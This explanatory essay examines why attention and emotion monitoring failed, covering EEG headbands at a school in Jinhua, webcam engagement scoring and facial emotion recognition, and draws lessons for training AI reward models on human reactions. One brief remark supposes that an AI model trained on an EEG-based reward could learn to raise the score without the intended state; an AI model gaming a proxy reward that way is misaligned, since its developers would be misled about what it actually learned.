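# What failed attempts to monitor attention and emotion teach about training AI on human reactions

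## What does it take to measure a mental state through a signal?

Attention and emotion monitoring uses sensors and software to estimate a person's mental state, such as whether a pupil is following the lesson, a driver is drowsy or a caller is angry. Schools, call centres, carmakers and software firms have deployed such systems since the 2010s. The sensors include cameras, microphones, steering sensors and electrodes in classroom headbands, and software turns their output into a score. Several deployments ended, but others spread, and some became compulsory.

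The record of failed attempts to monitor attention and emotion is relevant to AI because AI developers also rely on human reactions. For instance, they train a reward model to predict human approval, then use its scores to train another model. People in both fields want to know about a state that nobody can observe, such as attention or satisfaction, so they use something they can record in its place. Psychologists have argued for decades about when this substitution is safe, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

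### From the pupil to the decision

A monitoring system might report that "this pupil is attentive". Attention is a construct, something unobservable that a measurement is meant to capture. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out how to defend such measurements, described a construct as a postulated attribute of people that their test performance reflects. To produce a report about one child, the system's makers have to decide what attention means. They choose a proxy signal, an observable quantity that stands in for attention, such as where the eyes point. They also collect reference labels (engineers often say "ground truth"), the answers used to train and test the software. The software computes a score, and a teacher acts on it.

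Error can enter at each of these steps, and one well-documented system shows where. For *The Faces of Engagement*, Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues filmed 34 undergraduates with a webcam while the students played mentally taxing games on an iPad, and built software to recognise engagement from their faces.

Education researchers distinguish behavioural engagement (staying on task), emotional engagement (caring about it) and cognitive engagement (thinking hard). A student who does the work well but finds it dull is behaviourally engaged and emotionally disengaged, so a single score must misrepresent at least one of the two. Whitehill and colleagues chose to estimate "perceived engagement", meaning how engaged a student looks to an outside observer, reasoning that teachers already adapt their teaching to what they perceive. That choice is defensible, but it measures something much narrower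 than the word "engagement" suggests on a product page.

Where a student looks may not show what they are paying attention to. A student may stare out of the window while doing mental arithmetic, or look at the page while thinking about lunch. Poor light or a bad camera angle can also make the record of where the eyes point inaccurate.

The labels add their own errors. Student raters watched the recordings with the sound off and scored them from 1 (not engaged at all) to 4 (very engaged). They were told to rate how engaged the person appeared and to ignore what might really be happening in the person's head. A student caught mid-blink or glancing round the room therefore got a 1. Averaging over a clip mostly removes the effect of blinks, as Whitehill and colleagues note, but it doesn't correct the score of a student who habitually looks away to think. The reference label is itself a proxy,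 and the obvious alternatives, self-reports and teachers' checklists, have problems too. Some students think it is cool to report being bored and others find it embarrassing, while checklists with items like "sitting quietly" seem to measure obedience.

Software trained on raters' labels reproduces the mistakes the raters share as well as their insights. If the developers then test it on more labels from the same raters, each shared mistake counts as a correct answer, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with the raters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which brought measurement theory from the social sciences into computing, observes that people often treat inferred measurements as if they had been obtained directly and without error.

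The last step is the decision, where someone picks a threshold and attaches a consequence to it. A score good enough to compare two versions of a lesson across hundreds of pupils can still be far too noisy to justify reprimanding one child.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach start from height. Each reading is the true height plus an error:

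reading = true value + error

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But suppose the readings come from dating websites, where men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Another million profiles would make the average more precise without removing this bias. Random error is a problem of reliability, and systematic error is a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models that judge other models' output.

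Large swings in a score can show that it is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching skill does not change that much in a year, so the swing is evidence of a faulty score. But attention can change that sharply, sometimes within a minute, so an attention score that fluctuates might be faulty or might be right. Cronbach and Meehl made the general point that whether stability counts in a measure's favor depends on the theory of the construct.

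Another check is whether raters agree. On Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the raters in the engagement study reached 0.96 when separating high from low engagement and 0.56 across all four levels. Both figures are respectable, but agreement doesn't show that the ratings measure engagement. Raters who all follow a rule that a blink means disengagement will agree with each other even if the rule is wrong.

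Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome that matters, such as a crash or a test result. In the study by Whitehill and colleagues, engagement labels correlated at 0.47 with students' scores on a test after the session, about as well as a test before the session did (0.44). A correlation of 0.47 accounts for roughly 22% of the variation in scores. Someone who only wants to forecast test scores may not need to know more, but the correlation doesn't establish what the labels measure. Students who found the game easy may have looked more absorbed and also scored higher, even if engagement had no effect on their scores.

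Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl explain it with an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Calling it a measure of anxiety takes more evidence, because the test might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. In the example, ambition looks like a weak explanation because the test also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

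The two kinds of evidence in that example are called convergent and discriminant. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) insisted on both, with the convergent evidence coming from methods as different from each other as possible. Data on schoolchildren from the 1930s show why. When classmates rated one another, their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of what the ratings captured came from the method, presumably a general impression of the child, and very little came from courtesy. A camera system that scores both "attention" and "enthusiasm" could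 fail in the same way, with the two scores closely correlated because both depend on whether the face is pointing at the lens.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, which counts an arrest as reoffending. It would probably agree well with other scores that make the same assumption, and the agreement would hide that some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests follow no crime. Cronbach and Meehl had seen the same difficulty with expert judgement. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that disagrees with that rating may be no worse than the psychiatrist.

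Some American health systems chose patients for extra care with software that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Black patients had cost less than other patients with comparable needs because they had less access to treatment, so the score partly measured access, which is a failure of discriminant evidence. In one such program, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected.

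Indirect measurement can still work. At first, people could check the thermometer only against their own sense of hot and cold, but it became far more trustworthy than that sense. Cronbach and Meehl use it to argue that a measure can legitimately become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. This happened with the thermometer because its readings fit many independent regularities, such as constant melting points and the pressure of gases, and eventually a physical theory that explained them. An attention score would need similar evidence, which can be stronger or weaker, so its validity can't be settled once and for all.

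### Reasoning backwards from a signal

In laboratory studies, researchers usually put people into a state, such as anxiety, and record what changes in the brain or body. A monitoring product has to infer the state from the recording, which is called reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* explains that a brain pattern that appears when people report anxiety shows that someone is anxious only if the pattern is specific to anxiety. Cacioppo and Tassinary (1990) had made the same argument about physiological signals in general. Experiments that vary the state mostly measure the probability of the signal given the state, but monitoring requires the probability of the state given the signal.

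Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) × P(state) ÷ P(signal)

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, the psychologist Russell Poldrack illustrates the rule with weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and it never rains without clouds. Seeing clouds then raises the chance of rain from 20% to only 67% (0.2 ÷ 0.3).

Poldrack then tested a common inference in brain-imaging research, that activity in Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 19% of those that involved language (166 of 869) and 8% of those that did not (199 of 2,353). Seeing the activity would therefore raise the probability that a person is processing language from 0.5 to 0.69. This is weak evidence by the usual statistical convention,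 even though the inference was one of the textbook cases.

*When fixing problems kills personal development* calls it "overly pessimistic" to conclude, as some researchers have, that all reverse inference is invalid. This seems right, and Poldrack's own analysis supports it. The inference is stronger when the signal is more selective and when the state was already likely. For example, activity in a 40 mm cube of brain multiplied the odds of the state by 1.7, and when the region was narrowed to a 4 mm cube, activity multiplied them by 4.5. Poldrack adds that the same limits apply to any observable data, including behaviour, so replacing electrodes with a camera does not avoid them.

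How likely the state was to begin with is its base rate, and it matters more than most people expect. Imagine a detector of inattention with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of inattentive pupils) and 80% specificity (it leaves 80% of attentive pupils alone). Let 10% of pupils be inattentive at a given moment. For 100 pupils the expected counts are these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
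| Inattentive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Attentive | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 26 pupils flagged, 8 (about 31%) are inattentive and the other 18 are paying attention. The detector classifies 80 of the 100 pupils correctly, whereas one that never flagged anyone would classify 90 correctly.

Catching more of the inattentive pupils barely helps. With perfect sensitivity, the share of flags that are correct rises only to 36%, because the false alarms come from the much larger attentive group. Raising specificity to 98% instead lifts the share to 82%. The share also depends on how many of the pupils tested are inattentive. If the developers had tested the original detector on a sample in which half the pupils were inattentive, 80% of its flags would have been correct, but a school could learn very little from that figure about an ordinary lesson. Repeated readings can help if the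 errors are independent from one minute to the next, but they are not independent for a pupil who looks away to think.

### Three claims behind the word "validated"

Buyers tend to ask whether a device is validated, but *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine* points out that the word means different things to different people. A product description can fail to distinguish between three claims: that the sensor records the signal well, that the score tracks the mental state, and that acting on the score helps.

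In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) proposed three separate tests for wearable health monitors. Verification tests the sensor on a bench; for example, engineers mount a motion sensor on a shaking table whose acceleration they know. Analytical validation checks whether the algorithm turns the raw readings into the right bodily measure, such as a step count. Clinical validation checks whether that measure identifies or predicts the condition of interest in the people who will use the device. Clinical utility, meaning whether using the device improves people's health, needs separate evidence. Goldsack and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because the phrase means only the best measure that people currently agree on.

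In the student's case, a bench test could show that the camera produces a clean image, and a comparison with a precise eye tracker could show that the software measures gaze direction correctly. Neither test would show whether gaze tracks attention in this age group and this kind of lesson, which is again the construct question.

The claim that acting on the score helps needs separate evidence. Testing it means comparing classes whose teachers receive the scores with similar classes whose teachers do not, and the result could go either way however accurate the scores are. Jacobs and Wallach report that where school districts tied teachers' jobs to effectiveness scores, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. An accurate attention score could likewise teach pupils to keep their eyes on the board whether or not they are paying attention. An inaccurate score could also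 improve behaviour, because people act differently when they know that someone is measuring them, an effect called reactivity. Pupils might sit up straight for a week even if the electrodes in their headbands did not work.

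## What did classroom EEG headbands measure?

From late 2018, pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, in China's Zhejiang province, wore headbands that scored their attention during some lessons. The headbands came from BrainCo, a company Han Bicheng founded in 2015 while he was a doctoral student at Harvard. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Scientists have recorded EEG from people since the 1920s, and it is well established that it detects brain activity, but it is much less clear that software can measure a child's attention from the voltage on their forehead.

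### From a voltage to a score

A voltage is a difference between two points, so even the simplest headset needs two electrodes. *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Hong and Tai, 2019) described the Jinhua model as having one on the forehead and two behind the ears. NeuroSky, a Californian company whose cheap headsets are used in much of the research, places one above the left eye and clips another to the ear. This arrangement records a single channel of EEG, whereas *A Survey of EEG-Based Approaches to Classroom Attention Assessment in Education* (2025) lists a laboratory system with as many as 280 channels.

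The forehead is a convenient place for an electrode because no hair gets in the way, but it is also next to the eyes. The front of the eye carries a positive charge, and a moving eyelid conducts some of it to the forehead, producing a wave much larger than the brain's signal. This makes a forehead electrode a very good blink sensor. In *Controlling a Mouse Pointer with a Single-Channel EEG Sensor*, Molina-Cantero, Castro-García and colleagues (2021) let people steer a pointer with a NeuroSky headset, partly through deliberate double blinks, using a blink detector that is 98% accurate.

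Muscle activity is harder to remove than blinks. Software can remove most blinks by discarding any stretch of signal above a chosen voltage, but a frown or a clenched jaw produces a fainter signal that overlaps in frequency with the brain's, so a simple filter can't separate them. With dozens of electrodes, software can often distinguish muscle from brain activity by comparing how strongly each appears at different sites, which is impossible with a single channel. In The Wall Street Journal's video report from the school, *How China Is Using Artificial Intelligence in Classrooms*, the neuroscientist Theodore Zanto explained that an itch, a little fidgeting or a badly fitted electrode is enough to affect the signal. Most ten-year-olds have at least one of these problems during a lesson.

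After the cleaning, software works out how much of the signal's power falls in each of several frequency bands. Researchers usually link the bands to mental states roughly as follows, though the borders vary:

| Band | Frequency | Common association |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Cognitive control |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | Relaxation and rest |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Problem-solving, focused attention |
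| Gamma | Above 30 Hz | Processing of complex information |

A well-known way to combine them is a ratio:

engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

The ratio comes from aviation research at NASA. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, wanted a way to judge whether automated flight decks suit the people who operate them. Volunteers worked on a set of tasks while an EEG index controlled how much the computer handled. With negative feedback, a falling index gave the volunteer more manual work, which should push the index back up and keep the system stable. With positive feedback, a falling index gave the volunteer less to do, which should make the system unstable. They tried four candidate indices and three controls, and of the candidates this ratio came closest to the expected pattern.

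That is a reasonable way to choose a control signal, because it shows that the ratio responds when a person takes over work from a machine or hands it back. It is weaker evidence that the ratio measures attention, because taking over also involves moving the hands and eyes, and a child listening to a teacher isn't doing a similar task.

The formula has other problems when applied to signals from the forehead. Alpha power tends to fall when people concentrate, but according to the survey it falls mainly towards the back of the head. Theta lowers the index, even though researchers also associate it with directing attention. Muscle activity can also raise the index. If a pupil's signal contains 6 units of beta, 8 of alpha and 12 of theta, the index is 0.30. If the pupil then clenches their jaw, adding 4 units to the beta band, the index rises to 0.50 even though their brain activity hasn't changed.

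It is hard to say how closely commercial scores follow this formula. NeuroSky's headset produces an attention score from 0 to 100 every second, but the company has not published the algorithm. It has said only that the beta band strongly influences the result, as Molina-Cantero and colleagues note. Anyone can still compare a secret score with a test result or a person's behaviour, so Fuentes-Martinez, Romero and colleagues (2023) slightly overstate the problem when they say, in *Low-Cost EEG Multi-Subject Recording Platform for the Assessment of Students’ Attention*, that secret processing makes validation impossible. But outsiders can't check how much of the score comes from blinks and muscle activity, and a software update could make every earlier test outdated without anyone noticing.

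### What researchers compared the scores with

Bitner, Le and Pinkwart (2020), in *A Concurrent Validity Approach for EEG-Based Feature Classification Algorithms in Learning Analytics*, tested NeuroSky's attention score. They had 23 people learn Java syntax from a software tutor while wearing the headset, then compared the score with the power in the EEG bands. They concluded that the device represents attention accurately in a learning setting. But NeuroSky computes its score from EEG, so agreement with band power shows that the algorithm processes its input sensibly, but doesn't show that either number measures attention. Concurrent validity normally means agreement with an established measure of the same construct, and band power is not an established measure of attention.

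Self-reports are at least a source of evidence outside the headset. In *Assessing NeuroSky's Usability to Detect Attention Levels in an Assessment Exercise* (2009), Rebolledo-Mendez, Dunwell and colleagues had 40 computing students in Mexico answer questions from an avatar in the virtual world Second Life. Six recordings failed, three because the headset fitted badly and three because its battery ran out. The other 34 students rated their own attention on seven items adapted from the diagnostic criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as difficulty staying in one position. The researchers report a "positive correlation" between these ratings and the headset's score, but the coefficient in their accepted manuscript is −0.391. Higher ratings meant better attention, so a negative coefficient would mean that students who felt more attentive tended to get lower scores.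 The minus sign may well be a misprint, but even +0.391 would account for only about 15% of the variation. Molina-Cantero and colleagues later cited the study as showing that the score and self-reports agree.

*Moment-to-Moment Continuous Attention Fluctuation Monitoring through Consumer-Grade EEG Device* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used a much better reference label, based on response times in a long, monotonous test called a continuous performance task. Eighteen participants watched photographs fade into one another every 0.8 seconds. They pressed a key for each city and held back for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. People whose minds wander tend to respond erratically, sometimes too slowly and sometimes too fast, so the researchers labelled a moment "in the zone" when response times stayed close to the person's average and "out of the zone" when they strayed from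 it. They trained a separate model for each participant on the raw signal from a NeuroSky headset, and the models matched the labels 73.49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is evidence that one forehead electrode carries some information about attention, or at least about how steadily people respond. However, Zhang and colleagues divided the two states at the median, so about half of every session counted as inattentive however hard the person concentrated. They also tested each model on other moments from the same person's sessions, which tends to make accuracy look higher than it would be on another day. They avoided NeuroSky's own attention score because earlier studies disagreed about its validity, so their result can't be used to defend that score.

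They then tried something closer to a lesson. Another 24 people did the picture task for half an hour to calibrate the models and watched a 22-minute video on the history of psychology. The video paused ten times so that participants could report whether they had just been focusing on it. The models reached an average F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines the share of "on task" predictions that are correct with the share of on-task moments that the model detects, and a perfect score is 1.

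The figure is less impressive next to the base rate. Participants said they were on task at 172 of the 240 probes, so a program that ignored the EEG and always answered "on task" would score about 0.83 on the pooled answers. It would be right 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the models. The EEG did add something, since the models were right 80% of the time when they predicted "on task", but that is a small gain for half an hour of calibration. The participants also sat still and took no notes.

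*NeuroPilot* (Islam, Ishtiaque and colleagues, 2025) tested BrainCo's FocusCalm headband, which has three electrodes side by side on the forehead. The 20 participants were university students, 15 of them from the laboratory that supported the work. In the attentive condition, they watched a lecture in 30-second blocks and answered a multiple-choice question after each. A block was labelled attentive if the student answered correctly. In the inattentive condition, they stared at a blurred, silent video for five minutes and then sat with their eyes closed for another five. The model told the two conditions apart with 88.77% accuracy in people whose data was not used to train it.

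Closing the eyes changes the EEG a great deal, mainly by raising alpha power. Roughly half of the inattentive data came from people with their eyes closed, so a detector that recognised only closed eyes would reach about 75% accuracy. The model did better than that, so it must have picked out much of the staring too. But people staring at a silent blur differ from people watching a lecture in what they see and hear, as well as in attention. Teachers care about students who daydream through a lecture they can see and hear, and the inattentive condition included no one doing that. Some of this daydreaming probably happened in the attentive condition, before wrong answers, but Islam and colleagues left those blocks out.

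BrainCo's built-in attention and meditation scores alone gave 84.13% accuracy, while a model trained without any of the headband's ready-made readings reached only 76.44%. BrainCo's algorithm may be good at detecting either attention or closed eyes, but this design can't distinguish between the two.

The share of correct flags also depends on how many pupils are inattentive. If the model were right 88.77% of the time for both attentive and inattentive pupils, about 47% of its flags would be correct in a class where 10% were inattentive. At 28%, the off-task rate in the video experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about three quarters would be correct.

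Islam and colleagues also tested alerts on five people, who watched video for five minutes without them and five minutes with them. The average inattentive spell fell from 37.5 to 15.0 seconds. But the same model triggered the alerts and measured the improvement, so anything that changed the signal, such as sitting up in response to an alert, could count as better concentration.

Very little of this research involves children. Fuentes-Martinez and colleagues cite a review of 45 studies of attention using portable EEG, only four of which took place with pupils from secondary, middle or high schools. Their own study is the closest to a real lesson. They recorded 34 pupils aged 14 to 16 in a classroom, a few at a time, while the pupils watched a science video and answered questions that counted towards their marks. Average beta power correlated at 0.53 with their results, slightly higher than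 the 0.47 that Whitehill and colleagues found for engagement labels from faces.

That is decent criterion validity for a cheap device. But the correlation compares one pupil's 16-minute average with another's, so it can't show that the signal drops when a pupil stops paying attention. Pupils who are more able, or more anxious about their marks, might have more beta power throughout. None of these studies tested the Jinhua headbands on children of primary-school age.

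### What happened in Jinhua

Lessons with the headbands began with two minutes of meditation and a contest in which pupils' attention scores moved rockets up a screen. The pupils then kept the headbands on while software sent alerts to the teacher's computer and compiled a report. Max Newlon, president of BrainCo's American office, told Wang and colleagues that teachers have an intuition about who is engaged, and that the company wanted to turn that intuition into a metric. If that was the aim, the headbands were meant to measure something close to the "perceived engagement" that Whitehill and colleagues measured with a webcam, and it isn't obvious why this would require electrodes.

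The school had only 50 headbands, a gift from a former pupil who had invested in BrainCo. The company's plans were much larger. The Independent's *Chinese schools scanning children's brains to see if they are concentrating* described a trial with 10,000 pupils aged 10 to 17, and Wang and colleagues reported that BrainCo had shipped more than 20,000 headbands to China.

Their article caused an outcry there at the end of October 2019. According to Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students*, a hashtag about the school drew more than 220 million views on the social network Weibo. On 31 October, local education officials said the school would suspend use of the headbands because of concerns people had voiced online. An official added that teachers and parents had been positive about the headbands.

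Accounts conflict on who saw an individual child's data. The Wall Street Journal reported that a parents' chat group received each pupil's concentration level at ten-minute intervals. A sixth-grader told the newspaper that when his parents saw low levels in the school's reports, they rolled their eyes or made him face the wall and reflect on his mistakes. BrainCo replied in a statement that teachers received only averages and that parents were not allowed to see the reports, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*.

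The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves* gives two more accounts of where the data went. A teacher said that it went to a company server and that parents did not get all of it, while a BrainCo spokesman said that it never left the school's own database. The spokesman also said that no other school in China was using the headbands, which is odd because the company had shipped 20,000 of them.

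The school and the company may simply have understood the arrangement differently. Still, the boy's account is specific, and the headband's design supports it. According to product instructions cited in *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019), coloured lights on the headband show teachers and parents whether the wearer is focused, which is information about an individual child rather than a class average.

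BrainCo also said that people had misunderstood the product, which was meant to train concentration through meditation and games that respond to the pupil's EEG, not to monitor anyone. But in describing the classroom version, the company promised "real-time student engagement feedback". Training also depends on a valid score. A game in which a rocket rises with the score teaches pupils to raise the score, which may teach them to concentrate if the score reflects attention. If it partly reflects jaw tension, they may learn to tense their jaws instead. An AI model trained on an EEG-based reward would be open to the same problem. To support the training claim, BrainCo would have to show that pupils concentrate better afterwards, without the headbands.

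### Concentrating because the teacher can see

The teacher in The Irish Times had a simpler explanation of why the headbands seemed to work, which was that "the students will concentrate more than usual" because the data goes to the teacher. A language teacher at the school had similarly told Wang and colleagues that the headband was "a psychological hint". She said pupils felt as if someone were monitoring them, so they felt the need to read louder and pay attention.

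Both teachers were describing reactivity, which needs only a pupil who believes that the teacher will see a score.

Reactivity makes the school's good results hard to interpret. The language teacher said her class had climbed two places in the school's fourth-grade test rankings after half a semester. The headbands may have caused the rise, but so may ordinary variation between tests. Even if the headbands did cause it, the EEG may have contributed nothing. A fair trial would give some classes working headbands, some classes identical headbands that display invented scores, and some classes none. If the invented scores helped as much as the real ones, the school would not need to pay for EEG. A longer trial would also show whether any effect lasts once pupils get used to the headbands.

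A device can improve a lesson because pupils behave differently when they know they are being measured, even if it ranks them almost at random. The inaccurate rankings may hardly matter for the class as a whole if the children learn more, but they can still harm a child whose parents punish him for a low score.

Pupils' reactions to being monitored also affect the measurement. Reading louder moves the jaw and face more, and this muscle activity may raise the score of a pupil who isn't paying attention. Scores from a monitored lesson are also a poor guide to how attentive the same class is on an ordinary day.

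### After the suspension

BrainCo kept selling to schools. In September 2025, Hunterbrook Media's *BrainCo* reported that the company had won a contract in 2023 to supply headbands for schoolchildren in Ningxia, a region of north-western China. According to the contract, which Hunterbrook found in the government's procurement database, the "cognitive intervention system" is for monitoring pupils with "special needs". BrainCo told Hunterbrook that its reporting contained "unsubstantiated speculation" and "false information". According to the article, Hunterbrook's affiliated investment firm, Hunterbrook Capital, held no related positions at the time of publication, but this could change.

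A contract doesn't show how a school used the headbands or whether they worked. But the evidence is weakest for pupils with special needs. Fuentes-Martinez and colleagues excluded pupils with learning difficulties from their study. According to the survey, some studies have found more theta and less beta activity in people with ADHD. Either difference would lower the NASA ratio, so a score based on it could stay low for a child with these differences even when the child was following the lesson closely.

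A former BrainCo executive told Hunterbrook Media that the idea of picking up meaningful brain waves from sensors on someone's head was "pseudoscience-y". The experiment with the city and mountain pictures suggests this is too harsh. A single electrode does pick up something, but much less than a teacher would need to judge one child.

The company has prospered regardless. In July, Constantin described it as one of China's most valuable neurotechnology firms (*China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, 2026). In June, the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 cited media reports that BrainCo had filed confidentially at the start of the year for a Hong Kong stock-market listing (*博睿康火速披露招股书 强脑科技今年初递表港交所 脑机接口第一股将花落谁家*, 2026).

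Its best-established product is a bionic hand approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The hand responds to electrical signals in the wearer's remaining muscles. Wearers can easily spot errors because they see at once whether a finger closes when they mean to close it, but pupils and teachers have no similar way to check an attention score.

Consumer EEG devices are now worn around the ears as well as on the forehead. Neurable, an American company, builds sensors into headphones that give wearers a score for their focus. People who buy these choose to be measured and can ignore a score that seems wrong, so mistakes harm them less than they harmed the boy in Jinhua. But electrodes around the ear pick up a different mixture of brain and muscle activity, so the forehead studies aren't evidence that the headphones' scores are accurate.

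## Can a face show what a person feels?

Recognising emotion from a face sounds more plausible than scoring attention from a voltage on the forehead, because people read each other's faces all day and filming a face requires no electrodes. Companies have sold the idea with confidence. Microsoft offered a service, since withdrawn, to detect anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in pictures of people. It told customers that people in all cultures communicate these emotions with particular facial expressions.

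Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed decades of research on whether a face shows what a person feels. They found that faces carry some information about emotion, but much less than products that monitor emotion need.

### From a picture to an emotion word

The software first finds the face in the image. It then locates landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses them to straighten and crop the picture. Some systems then assign an emotion word directly from the pixels, while others first work out which parts of the face have moved.

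Researchers usually describe those movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Raising the inner corners of the eyebrows is action unit 1, and lowering the brows is action unit 4. The system codes movements without identifying the emotion behind them. Action unit 4 is part of the textbook expression of anger, but people also lower their brows when they concentrate.

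Software that codes action units agrees with expert human coders more than 90% of the time when the faces are posed, evenly lit and seen from the front, according to Barrett and colleagues. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, the accuracy of 38 algorithms fell below 83% and their F1 scores below 0.65. Newer software may well do better, but even perfect coding would achieve only what Goldsack and colleagues call analytical validation, and would not show what the movement meant.

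A classifier assigns an emotion to a face. Developers train it by showing it many labelled faces and adjusting it until its answers match the labels, so its answers depend on where the labels come from. In many training sets, people posed the faces, and the label is the instruction they received, such as "look angry". In others, observers name an emotion for each face. The labels rarely come from the people in the pictures.

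In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) report that English speakers in India rated 247,292 YouTube clips of faces, and that their classifier learned to predict what share of raters would choose each emotion word. Pocket's *facial expressions do not reveal emotions* criticises a study of more than six million internet videos because the study's software also learned from raters.

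Emotion-detection software learns to predict observers' judgements, as did the engagement detector that Whitehill and colleagues built. If an employee smiles politely through a meeting that bores her and observers label the clip "happy", the software learns to label her happy too. Anyone who claims that a product detects what people feel therefore needs evidence that the observers are right.

### Angry people who don't scowl

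Inferring anger from a scowl is a reverse inference, like inferring a state of mind from brain activity. Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for such inferences from faces. They use "reliability" to mean how consistently an emotion produces the expected face, not whether repeated measurements agree.

| Criterion | What it requires of a scowl | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Angry people usually scowl | Weak: more than chance, but far from usual |
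| Specificity | People seldom scowl unless they are angry | Largely unknown, because most studies don't report it |
| Generalisability | Both hold across situations and cultures | Limited: no study had measured spontaneous faces in remote, small-scale societies |
| Validity | People who scowl really are angry | Studies almost never address it |

To assess how reliably people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, the review draws on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. The reviewers adopted benchmarks that class 20% to 39% as weak reliability and 70% or more as strong. The intensity of the expected face correlated at 0.32 with measures of the emotion, so each accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other.

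People often quote a different figure, that angry people scowl about 30% of the time. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to the review, but that is hard to reconcile with the review's accepted manuscript, where the range stops at 25%. At either rate, software that relies on scowls to detect anger would miss most of it.

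Smiles are an example of the specificity problem. People can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, even though it has a reputation as the mark of real happiness. They often do so to show friendliness or submission. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

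Validity is the hardest criterion because nobody has an independent test for anger. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry, and brain-imaging patterns that separate emotions in one study tend not to reappear in the next. Researchers therefore compare faces with self-reports, or assume that a film clip chosen to make people angry has done so. Some of the weak correlation between faces and feelings may come from poor labels, since a clip can fail to anger someone and people can misreport their feelings. Better labels might make faces look more informative, but a product developer would need those labels to show it.

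People make the expected faces much more consistently when researchers ask them to pose an emotion. Across several cultures, the evidence for a common pose is moderate to strong for anger, fear and surprise. A classifier trained on posed faces therefore learns a widely known convention that few people follow when they are actually angry.

### What professional actors do

Le Mau and colleagues suspected that people pose stereotypical expressions partly because experimenters give them so little detail, often a single sentence such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it". They used two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given professional actors detailed scenes to play. In one scene, a biker leaves a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley.

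The researchers used 604 of the photographs. A group of 839 people read the scenes without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each evoked 13 emotions, and three experts coded the actors' action units by hand. (They had rejected automatic coding because it got certain action units systematically wrong.) The researchers then compared each face with the textbook face for the emotion in its scene:

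match score = 2 × action units the two faces share ÷ total action units in both faces

If the textbook face has four action units, the actor's face has three, and two of these appear in both, the score is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. A perfect match scores 1.

The median score was below 0.4 for most emotions. Happiness scored 0.50, and fear and surprise scored 0.44. Awe scored 0.63, but only two photographs showed it. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderate scores for both reliability and specificity, and none of the three came close to 0.7, the threshold for a strong score.

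Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger photographs, but about half of all scowls were for scenes that evoked something else. That share depends on how common the anger scenes were. They made up 128 of the 604 scenes, or 21%, which means actors scowled in roughly 8% of the others. If the same rates held in an office where people were angry 5% of the time, only about one scowl in six would mean anger.

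The study is limited because it used still photographs, which don't capture the movement of an expression, and because nobody recorded what the actors felt. Good actors also avoid clichés, so their faces may vary more than other people's. But they were trying to show emotion, and employees on video calls usually aren't.

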